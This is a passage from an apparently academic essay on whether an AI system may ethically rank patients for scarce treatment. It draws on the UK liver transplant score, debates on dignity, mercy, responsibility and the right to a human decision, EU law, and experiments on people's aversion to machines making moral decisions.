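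Eckersley's argument therefore gives the hospital little reason to avoid choosing or to prefer a human decision-maker, but it does give good reason to limit claims about what the system has proved. The proof could show that Dan ranks last on every standard the hospital accepts, but any proof that Carla should come before Ana would depend on how the hospital had chosen to weight those standards.

### The UK's liver transplant score

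The UK has used a formula to choose between patients for several years. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that until 2018 the transplant service offered livers to hospitals by region, and within each hospital the livers went to patients according to need. The service introduced a national scheme on 20 March 2018. The scheme aims to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's public description, *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

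When a suitable liver becomes available, the scheme calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible adult. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another predicts how long they would live with this particular liver. The score is the difference between the two. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the score uses 28 facts about the donor and the recipient. The British Liver Trust says the score changes with each liver, and the patient with the highest score receives the offer. The most urgent cases and some rarer conditions go through separate routes.

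The standard is roughly life-years gained, but the specification counts only the first five years because the service had good data only for that period. Suppose a woman of 30 would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a man of 62 would live 2 without and 4.5 with. Her score is 1 year and his is 2.5, so he gets the liver. But if she would live another 40 years with the transplant and he would live another 15, she would gain 36.5 years and he would gain 13.

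This example is close to how Narayanan and colleagues describe the real scheme. They report that predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, so it hardly affects the order. The score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, even though its supporters' main reason for adopting it was that it predicted survival after one. A patient group warned in 2015 that a five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people.

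*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, identified a different problem, which affected patients with cancer. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the letter, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who did not have cancer. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The service had used separate models, based on different data, for patients with and without cancer. Each formula could look reasonable by itself, so the fault became clear only when someone ran both on simulated patients.

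Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), a group of clinicians in Leeds and London, replied to the letter in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader who commented on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, two of the clinicians' points were that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns, and that the score reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first point could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it would not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted survival without a transplant.

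The effect on younger patients became a public controversy in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that a score would decide her priority, and found that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. She saw how strongly the score depended on age when she used an online calculator built by a team that included one of the *Lancet* critics. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. Narayanan and colleagues say that another *Lancet* study, in 2024, confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

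NHS Blood and Transplant disputed the specialist's claim. A spokesperson said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that younger patients could reach the top of the list, but not that the score measured their benefit correctly, which was the main complaint. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, citing the BBC, reports that before the scheme began, patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than those over 60. It gives two figures for the gap afterwards, 156 days and more than 200.

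The scheme's defenders also have evidence that it saves lives. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. The improvement is less clear over a longer period. Before the change, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, completed in October 2025. In the years after the change, the share ranged from 6 to 12 per cent.

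The same review records a mistake that a formal proof might well have caught. On 11 September 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, the service accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected the number of patients on the lists for individual offers, and the service removed it eight days later. If each hospital could have checked every list against a committed version of the program, someone could have noticed on the first day. But the five-year limit was part of the specification, so this check would not have caught it or the implausible predictions about cancer.

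Correcting the specification took much longer. When statisticians tried to update the score in 2021, they got what NHS Blood and Transplant called "unexpected results", which they traced to the choice of which year's patients to use as a baseline. The service adopted new estimates in October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues say this revision corrected the bias against cancer patients but left the five-year limit in place. In May 2023 the service also stopped counting whether patients without cancer were already in hospital.

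A formal review then went further. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, responded to a September 2025 draft of the review in its statement *NLOS*. According to the charity, the draft recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and other clinical factors, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. This would change the standard as well as the specification, since need and benefit can favour different patients. Narayanan and colleagues had considered removing age altogether but disliked doing so, because leaving out a sensitive variable often fails to remove a bias and can make it worse. They suggested collecting better data, or adjusting the score so that recipients' ages matched what society considers fair.

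The draft also recommended a tool for calculating scores and a way for patients to appeal. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for the service to publish it in a form patients could understand. The review was complete by December 2025, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the same doctor who co-wrote the *Lancet* critique two years earlier.

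## Whether the decider must be a human being

Sarah Meredith could not appeal against her liver score or have a doctor override it, and she also had reason to think that it treated young patients badly. The fifth premise implies that if the score had measured everyone's benefit correctly, she would have had no complaint, because a choice that meets the other four conditions is ethical whoever or whatever makes it.

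Critics of machine deciders reply that life-and-death decisions require something only people can supply. They have suggested mercy, an understanding of death, a willingness to listen, and the ability to answer for the result. Some also object to living under a power they cannot remove.

### A coin has no mind either

Lotteries are a good test of these objections. Tossing a coin involves no understanding or mercy and provides no explanation, yet many people think it is a fair way to choose between people with equal claims. In 1842 a court in Philadelphia tried Alexander Holmes, a sailor who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat after the *William Brown* sank. The judge, Henry Baldwin, told the jury that people in an equal position should have drawn lots, since no other method put those with equal rights on an equal footing. If the only objection to a machine were that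 it has no mind, the same objection would apply to drawing lots.

Suppose a hospital's computer generates a random number to decide whether Ana, Ben or Carla gets the ventilator. Few people would complain that the computer lacked compassion. They might well complain if the same computer ranked the three patients using information about their lives, because it would then be judging people, even though it would have no more of a mind than before.

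If Ben loses a lottery, he has had bad luck, and nobody has suggested that the others had a better claim, but if he ranks third, something has assessed him and put two people ahead of him. The political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries are useful because they keep all reasons out of a choice, including bad ones. Anyone can also understand how a lottery works before agreeing to it.

But a human judge differs from a lottery in most of the ways a machine does. The Seattle committee also assessed people and put some ahead of others. Ben's complaint about being judged is therefore mainly an objection to the second premise, that a fair standard for ranking people exists. To reject the fifth premise, he needs a complaint about the machine that he could not make about a doctor who used the same standard and reached the same result.

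Ben might say that the doctor is mortal too and may need a ventilator one day, so she lives under the rule she applies to him. Trial by jury rests partly on the similar idea that people should be judged by their equals. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) thinks the American right to a jury trial would probably prevent a machine from deciding facts about guilt, and that this might be evidence of a widely shared moral intuition. However, people could meet Ben's demand by choosing the standard themselves and living under it. A health minister who chose it but kept a private ventilator at home would fail his test despite being human.

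### Dignity and the understanding of death

Much of the argument about dignity comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack both morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it.

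1. A decision to kill someone respects that person's dignity only if the decider understands what a human life is worth.
2. A machine cannot understand this.
3. So a machine that decides to kill someone violates that person's dignity, even if a human being would have been right to make the same decision.

The second premise may be true of the weapons Heyns and Asaro had in mind, but it is less certain for a superintelligent system that could predict exactly what Ben's death would mean to him and everyone who knows him. Someone could reply that real understanding requires having a life to lose. The system would then fail that requirement however much it knew, but so would a coin. A defender of lotteries could answer that the people who decide to toss the coin understand death. The people who decide to use the machine could understand it too, although they would leave much more of the reasoning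 to the machine.

The first premise is also an objection to weapons that aren't autonomous. A landmine doesn't understand the worth of the person who steps on it, and a gunner who shells a map reference may know nothing about the people there. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

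Huq distrusts the word "dignity" unless someone says exactly what it means. He cites Leslie Meltzer Henry, who found five uses of the word in United States Supreme Court opinions. He also doubts that human deciders always treat people with more dignity. An official with a long queue of welfare claimants may rank each one in a few minutes, discuss their failings in front of others, and take a dislike to some. Huq notes that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The candidates in Seattle might also have preferred a machine to seven strangers who discussed their churchgoing and savings.

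Dignity matters most in selection for death, but a human decider doesn't solve the problem there. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed a hijacked plane to be shot down, even though human beings would have given the order. If doctors kill A for organs, the surgeon's understanding of the value of A's life doesn't make A any better off. In selection for rescue, the illness kills Ben, and a doctor who gives the ventilator to Carla may wish she had another for him. That makes it harder to see how a machine's ranking could violate Ben's dignity if the doctor's ranking would not.

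### Mercy

A soldier may hold fire even though the laws of war permit him to shoot, because he sees a frightened man and not just a target. People who want human deciders often have this kind of restraint in mind. They argue that a machine cannot be an ethical decider, because an ethical decider must be able to show mercy and a machine can only apply its rule.

Huq replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right. Officials show it at their discretion, so nobody is entitled to it, and it has become rare even in criminal justice. A governor who pardons one prisoner may take nothing from the others, but a doctor who gives one patient the only ventilator out of mercy always deprives another. If Ben's tears move the doctor to give him the machine, Carla, who may be unconscious and unable to move anyone, goes without it.

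People may want something broader than mercy. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants discussed machines that diagnose strokes, screen job applicants, score borrowers and help the police. They thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and at applying rigid criteria, but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgement. They thought that if AI made the decisions, people would lose what Woodruff and colleagues call *negotiability*, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. The participants were judging the machines of late 2019, which were much less capable than today's.

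People want to negotiate partly to give the decider information. A borrower may want to explain that she missed a payment because she was in hospital. The system in the thought experiment would already know this and could take it into account if the standard allowed. People also want to influence the decision, and a confident, well-educated patient usually has more influence than a frightened one.

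But flexibility also helps in situations that a rule's writers did not foresee. A person can see that the rule no longer serves its purpose, while a system that follows its specification exactly may keep applying it. Huq gives a similar reason for sometimes preferring human deciders, since people can leave the aims of the law partly open and revise them over time. He adds that the power to revise could instead belong to, for instance, a body that reviews the rules. In a hospital, such a body could correct the specification for everyone instead of making an exception for whoever asked.

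Mercy can also hinder a massacre, because some people refuse orders to kill and the government has to find enough who will obey. An army of obedient machines would remove that obstacle. This is a serious reason to keep people involved in killing, since real governments may choose vile standards. It is a weaker objection to the system in the case, whose standard is assumed to be fair.

### Reasons and the right to contest a decision

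Huq also discusses the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case suggests an argument that everyone should have a right to a human decision, because people have relevant information that a machine lacks and only a human being can hear it and act on it.

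An all-knowing system would already have Taylor's information. Huq rejects the argument even for ordinary machines, because reviewers make mistakes as well as correct them. He cites research in which probation officers made a risk assessment less accurate overall by overriding it. In 2005 the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", under which courts could examine whether a system used sound data and met the requirements of due process, privacy and equality.

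Appeals are especially difficult when patients need the same ventilator. If Ben persuades a panel to give it to him, the panel takes it from Carla, who should then have a hearing too. All three patients could die while the panel hears their appeals.

People can contest the standard as well as the facts, though, and individual cases often show what is wrong with a rule, as Meredith's did with the liver score. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation before a system makes any decisions. In a hospital, a successful challenge could change the rule for later patients even if it came too late for the person who brought it.

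Someone who loses a lottery can be told only that their number wasn't drawn, and can contest only whether the draw was rigged. That seems acceptable because the winner wasn't chosen for a reason. In a ranking, the winner is chosen for a reason, so the loser can fairly ask what it was. The system in the case could explain its choice better than most doctors, whose judgements may depend on impressions they cannot fully describe. The demand for reasons therefore supports using the system, provided that people can understand its explanation.

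Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, add that people must be able to predict the decisions of machines that take over social functions. They compare this with the courts' practice of following precedent, which may look inefficient to an engineer but lets people plan their lives. A published standard based on survival would give patients some idea of their priority, but a ranking that drew on thousands of facts about each person might surprise everyone, even if it were proven fair.

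Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it, with stricter conditions for health data. A parliament could therefore authorise a machine to allocate ventilators if the law included suitable safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review after the decision.

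The European Commission has proposed changing the article. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The existing article still applies, since talks will not begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

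The EU's AI Act treats emergency triage systems as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee them. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) describes changes under which those rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028.

A right to a human decision could become more widely established even if Huq's arguments are sound. Shany (2023) examines how campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights, and lists broad political support as one justification, alongside moral claims and analysis of the problem.

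### Who answers for the deaths

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would leave a gap in responsibility.

1. It is wrong to wage war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous machine chooses, because they could neither predict nor control it.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible either, for the same reason.
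4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Lotteries are unpredictable too, but they leave no such gap in responsibility. If a hospital allocates a ventilator by lot and Ana dies, the managers who adopted the lottery answer for using it, even though they didn't know who would lose. They could answer for a machine in the same way. They would have approved its standard, checked its proof and put it in charge, so they could not plausibly deny any responsibility for its ranking.

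This reply is weaker if the managers don't understand what they approved. The possible results of a coin toss are obvious in advance, but a machine with a faulty specification may produce results that no one intended, as the liver score did with cancer patients. Even then, the managers could be responsible for using a system whose faults they had not looked for.

People may not actually hold officials responsible for the machine's decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that bureaucrats often avoid blame for disasters by following procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is at fault. They warn that the "provably disinterested judgment" of a machine could shield officials even better. Giving officials the power to override it may not help, because they can blame the machine if they follow it but will be blamed themselves if they override it and are wrong.

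The proof in the thought experiment would make the refuge more attractive. If Ben's family asked why he died, the hospital could hand them a thousand pages of valid reasoning. The proof would show that the hospital had followed its standard, but the people who chose that standard would still owe the family an explanation for their choice.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether people escape punishment by delegating to machines. They asked 149 people at a German university to solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was another person for some participants and, for the others, an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The affected participants could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

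When the outcome was bad, participants gave an average of 8.53 units to choosers who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to those who had used the algorithm, a difference of about 44 cents. With a human agent, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, and the difference was not statistically significant. So people treated choosers a little more leniently when a machine had failed. The evidence is weak, because the result only just reached significance and the researchers did not directly test whether the machine's effect was larger than the human agent's. Choosers also did not delegate significantly more often to the algorithm than to the human agent. How people react to losing a small bonus may not be a good guide to how they would react to a death.

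Blame can fall on the wrong people too. Feier and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame for an accident outside their control. They also describe how, after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. A hospital could reduce both risks by publicly naming in advance who is responsible for the standard, the data and the decision to use the system.

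### Living under a power that nobody can remove

Even if the system ranks people fairly every time and the hospital's managers accept full responsibility, people may object to depending on it. Pettit, whose view of legitimate states came up earlier, describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination and thinks it makes the slave unfree.

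The argument is that people are dominated by anything that has power over them they cannot control, however well it behaves. It implies that an all-knowing machine that nobody can overrule or switch off would dominate people. This differs from the worry that the machine might become cruel, because it applies even if we stipulate that the machine never will, just as we can stipulate that the master will always be kind.

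A lottery has no will, so it cannot dominate anyone, although the people who run it might. A computer program that only applies a published standard is similar, and the power belongs to whoever can rewrite the standard. A superintelligent agent with aims of its own would be more like a master, because a proof that its current ranking is fair does not limit what it does later.

A stronger proof could guarantee that the agent will apply the same standard forever, but then people could not change the standard either. If they adopted chance of survival as the standard this year and later came to think that fair innings was fairer, they would be stuck with a rule they no longer accepted. Even if Ana had a say in choosing the standard, her grandchildren would have none.

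This seems to be the best objection to the fifth premise. A choice can be fair, accurate and proven while the people subject to it have no way to revise the standard or replace the decider. But the objection does not require a human being to make each choice, because human deciders can dominate people too. The candidates in Seattle did not know who was on the committee and had no way to remove its members. A machine whose standard people could regularly review, and which they could switch off, might leave them freer than a human committee that answered to nobody.

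People would have to be able to switch the system off in practice. If a hospital had relied on it for thirty years and no longer had doctors who could do triage without it, a vote to remove it might have little effect. Majorities could also misuse this power, but constitutional limits, such as Germany's ban on weighing life against life, can restrain them without letting a machine make the final decision.

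Huq sympathises with worries about power but doubts that a right to a human decision would address them. The most likely users of these systems are governments and large companies, which have the data and computers and already have far more power than the people they deal with. Letting a single patient demand a human reviewer does little to change that imbalance. Huq thinks breaking up concentrations of power would be a more direct response.

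### The case for letting machines decide

Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives seven reasons people might leave moral decisions to AI, but does not claim that they outweigh the risks. The first is speed. A self-driving car that comes upon an accident may have to choose between braking hard and swerving towards another vehicle, and its passenger cannot take over in time. Another is scale, since people could not review millions of small decisions about who sees a sensitive advertisement. Machines can also be cheaper. A government health hotline might use AI to decide which callers speak to its few human staff, and spend the savings on preventing disease.

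These reasons have little force when three patients need one ventilator and a doctor has an hour to think, but they matter more when an earthquake injures ten thousand people.

Conitzer's example of complex optimisation is closer to the thought experiment. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with one another. Each swap rules out others, and finding the arrangement that produces the most transplants is a hard computational problem. With twenty possible swaps, each either in or out of the plan, there are more than a million combinations to check. The largest number of transplants may not be the right aim, because someone may think that age, health or dependants should count. A committee cannot look through a million plans, and a computer can only draw up a shortlist by using some moral standard.

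A machine may also assess consequences better than people do, for instance when weighing a new drug's likely benefits against its side effects. Conitzer thinks this use is riskier, because people may be unable to check reasoning they don't follow. His other reasons are that people decide badly when they are tired, ill or drunk, or when they have a stake in the result, and that they can be biased without knowing it. A fixed system also cannot be bribed as people can, and auditors can test it on as many invented patients as they like.

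Some evidence suggests that machines can do better than people in practice. Huq cites research by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes on people arrested for domestic violence. About 20 per cent of those whom judges released offended again, and the researchers estimated that machine predictions could have cut this to 10 per cent. Huq also describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement under pressure from residents, and found far fewer bad pipes.

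In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to arguments that start from the flaws of human deciders. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that such arguments leave out how complex both human and machine decisions are. They are right that proving judges biased does not prove a machine fair, since it may have learned from the judges' records. But the system in this case has, by assumption, a fair standard and the correct facts. Someone who still prefers a doctor who is tired and has favourites has to explain why having a human decide justifies the deaths her mistakes cause.

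### A machine that advises and a person who decides

An obvious and often popular compromise is to let the machine recommend and a person decide. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required something similar in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Under the same principle, a hospital's system could rank Ana, Ben and Carla, and a doctor would read the ranking, talk to the patients and choose.

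This arrangement seems to answer several objections, because the doctor understands death, can show mercy, listens to patients and takes responsibility. Whether it does answer them depends on what she does with the recommendation.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, and signing is easier than revising. The referee would formally be the decider but may have little influence on the decision.

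Giving the reviewer more time would not always help. Suppose a machine chooses between two patients a hundred times and picks the one whom the standard favours in 95 cases. A doctor reviews every choice. She catches three of the five mistakes, but she also overrules six of the correct choices, so the final score falls to 92. In general, if the machine is right in a share *m* of cases, and the doctor overrules a share *c* of its mistakes and a share *f* of its correct choices, the combined accuracy is

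*m* + (1 − *m*)*c* − *mf*

This is higher than *m* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). When the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the doctor must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct choice. At 99 per cent, she must be more than 99 times as likely. If the machine is always right, she departs from the standard every time she overrules it.

The compromise therefore makes most sense for imperfect machines whose mistakes people can recognise, such as an obviously wrong age for Ben. With the system in the thought experiment, the doctor would either agree with the ranking or make it worse. Requiring her signature might comfort people, but it could also make her a crumple zone in Elish's sense, responsible for deaths she could not sensibly have prevented.

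Conitzer sees a similar problem with transparency. One advantage of committing to a machine is that everybody knows the rule in advance, but a person who can overrule it at will brings back the risk of favouritism. He suggests allowing an override only when a supermajority of human judges agrees. That would protect the rule from one doctor's sympathies and still leave a way to stop an outrageous result. However, a panel might be too slow for a patient who needs a ventilator within the hour.

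People have more to do away from the bedside. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) argues that the existing right to a human decision has failed both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He wants human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead of relying on a person within it. In a hospital, people could choose the standard before the machine ranked anyone, hear complaints afterwards, and keep the power to change or stop the system. All of these tasks would still be useful even if the machine's predictions were perfect.

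The doctor could also still make a real decision, if the standard left one to her. When chance of survival is the only standard, perfect foresight often leaves patients tied. She could then toss a coin and tell those who lost in person.

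## What experiments show about machines as deciders

Many people dislike the idea of a machine making decisions like these, and psychologists have tried to find out why. They usually describe the same decision to two groups, telling one that a human made it and the other that a machine did. If one group finds the decision less acceptable, the reason must be who made it, or what people assume about that kind of decider.

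### Cars, operations and missile strikes

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, used this method with people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In one experiment, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and half read that a computer program would. They then rated how appropriate this was, whether this decider should make the decisions, and whether it should be forbidden from doing so. On a combined scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more acceptable, the human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80.

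These participants may have expected the program to cause more deaths. To test this, Bigman and Gray wrote stories in which a human and a machine make the same choice with the same result. In one, a car has hit a child called Jason and damaged his spinal cord. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In another, a military drone finds a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad, and either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire a missile.

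| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, outcome not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole, outcome not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Operation, the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Operation, the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Missile misses the terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Missile strike, average of a good and a bad outcome | 1.90 | 3.53 |

The machine scored lower every time, even when Jason recovered completely. In the last experiment, half the participants read that the missile had killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. This outcome made the decision more acceptable overall but did not significantly narrow the gap between CompNet and the colonel.

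The wording of some stories may have favoured the humans. In the story where Jason dies, participants read that Dr Jones had a great capacity for compassion and that HealthComp had none. The parole story mentioned the emotional testimony of victims, which people might not expect a computer to understand. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the experiment about the four children without mentioning compassion, CompNet still scored lower than the colonel (1.65 versus 2.77).

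None of these stories quite matches the case. Jason isn't competing with another patient, so nobody has to rank him. The missile strike is closer to selecting people to die. The gap between human and machine was 0.7 to 0.9 points for the operations and 1.1 to 1.6 points for the missile strikes. People may object more to machines that kill than to machines that try to save someone, but the stories differ in too many other ways to be sure.

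### When the machine is better than the doctor

People consider more than success rates when choosing between a human and a machine decider. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people whether a doctor, Dr Jones, or a machine, HealthComp, should decide about Jason's operation. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, only 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95 per cent and Dr Jones's was 75 per cent, 72 per cent chose HealthComp. Most participants were willing to give up a human decider for a large enough improvement, but more than a quarter chose the doctor even though 20 more decisions in every hundred would turn out badly.

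The effect disappeared when people judged only one decider. In a further experiment, about 400 people read that doctors' decisions succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. Each then rated either Dr Jones or HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. The success rate made no significant difference. HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr Jones 2.94. Even with a 95 per cent success rate, HealthComp scored 2.63, compared with 2.94 for Dr Jones at 75 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

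Bigman and Gray think the machine's advantage is easier to notice when people compare it with the doctor. That is plausible, but participants who rated HealthComp alone also knew how well doctors usually do. A better record didn't significantly help Dr Jones either. So the ratings may show who people think has the right to decide about Jason, and the choices may show whom they would pick if they had to.

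Both reactions could matter in a hospital. Managers deciding whether to buy a system will compare its results with those of their doctors. A family whose relative has died will know only about the decider in their case, and a better success rate may not make the decision more acceptable to them.

### Whether the machine seems to have a mind

Bigman and Gray think people object to machines partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. They distinguish *agency*, the ability to think, plan and act on one's intentions, from *experience*, the ability to feel such things as pain, fear and compassion. In the parole experiment, participants rated the decider from 1 to 5 on six abilities of each kind. The human committee averaged 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience. CompNet averaged 2.73 for agency but only 1.20 for experience, so participants thought it could think to some extent but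 hardly feel.

The researchers then used a statistical method called mediation analysis to estimate how much of the objection to the machine came from thinking that it lacked a mind. In the parole experiment, the machine scored about 1.6 points lower than the committee. After the researchers adjusted for perceived agency and experience, a gap of about 0.6 points remained. Perceived mind could therefore account for roughly 60 per cent of the objection. In both experiments on Jason's operation, and in the missile experiment in which four children die, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

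But the analysis does not clearly show which part of the mind matters. Agency accounted for more of the gap than experience in the parole experiment, but less in the missile experiment. When Jason recovered, only agency had a significant effect. These results only partly support the view that people object to machines because machines can't feel.

The analysis also can't prove that people object *because* the machine seems mindless. They might dislike the decision first and then rate the decider poorly on everything, including its mind. The missile experiment with two outcomes showed some sign of this. Participants thought the deciders had more mind when the strike succeeded than when it failed (averages of 2.89 and 2.56), although a missile's success is very little evidence of whether whoever fired it can think or feel.

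A better test is to vary how much mind the machine seems to have and see whether people accept it more. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of HealthComp. In one version it had a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, and in the other it had an expressive voice and said it could feel them. People rated the expressive version higher for experience (1.95 against 1.14), but not significantly more acceptable as a decider (2.43 against 2.29). The researchers suggest that a machine with feelings also seems creepy, which could have cancelled out any benefit. However, the test was weak, because few people believed that even the expressive version could feel much.

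A similar experiment with a human decider worked better. Participants read about a Colonel Jones who was high or low in agency and high or low in experience. He scored 3.27 when high in agency and 2.71 when low, and 3.24 when high in experience and 2.76 when low. So people also care about the minds of human deciders. But even the low-experience colonel scored well above the 1.90 that CompNet received in the experiment this one was modelled on. The two scores come from different groups of people, but they suggest that people object to machines for more than their lack of feeling.

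The system in the thought experiment can plan, reason and foresee consequences better than any doctor, so people who object to low agency should object to it less than they did to CompNet. But people who want a decider with experience, meaning one that can feel, might object just as much, since nothing in the thought experiment gives the system feelings.

### The belief that machines maximise

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, offer a different explanation. They found that people expect algorithms to be more likely than humans to maximise some measured outcome, such as the number of lives saved. People dislike this approach to moral trade-offs, so they disapprove of algorithms making them.

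This fits the missile strike well. People might imagine CompNet multiplying the value of killing a terrorist by the chance of success and subtracting a figure for each child, while Colonel Jones agonises over whether he may put the children at risk at all. It fits Jason's operation less well, because nobody has to sacrifice one person for another. But people could still suspect that a statistical system would treat Jason as one case among thousands.

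If Dietvorst and Bartels are right, part of the objection to machines as deciders is to maximising, and a hospital could reduce it by using a different standard. People should then object less to a machine that drew lots among Ana, Ben and Carla than to one that always chose the patient with the most expected life-years. If people instead object because a machine has no mind, they should object to both, unless they excuse the lottery because it doesn't judge anyone.

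Bigman and Gray told participants what the machine decided and what happened afterwards, but not what rule it had followed. Two deciders can make the same choice for different reasons, so the experiments could not control for what participants guessed about the machine's reasons. The system in the case would publish its standard, so people would have less to guess about.

### What people who build self-driving cars think

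Most participants in these experiments had probably never built a machine that could kill someone. *‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports interviews, held between March 2022 and July 2023, with 46 experts on self-driving cars, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing or testing them. One topic was whether a car that makes a life-or-death choice in a collision differs from a human driver who makes the same choice.

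Sixteen experts thought the car wouldn't really be deciding, because its choices would come from its designers, its data or its surroundings. One of them compared it to a lion, which can kill people without anyone calling it ethical or unethical. On this view, the complaint that machines have no feelings may be misdirected, since the designers who decide do have feelings.

However, some of the same experts also complained that cars lack empathy, intuition or a moral compass. Both views can be true, although Milford and colleagues see a tension between them. A parliament decides the speed limit, but a speed camera can't detect that a driver is rushing a dying passenger to hospital. Similarly, a car's designers will not see the particular person in front of it, although they may have thought carefully about collisions in general.

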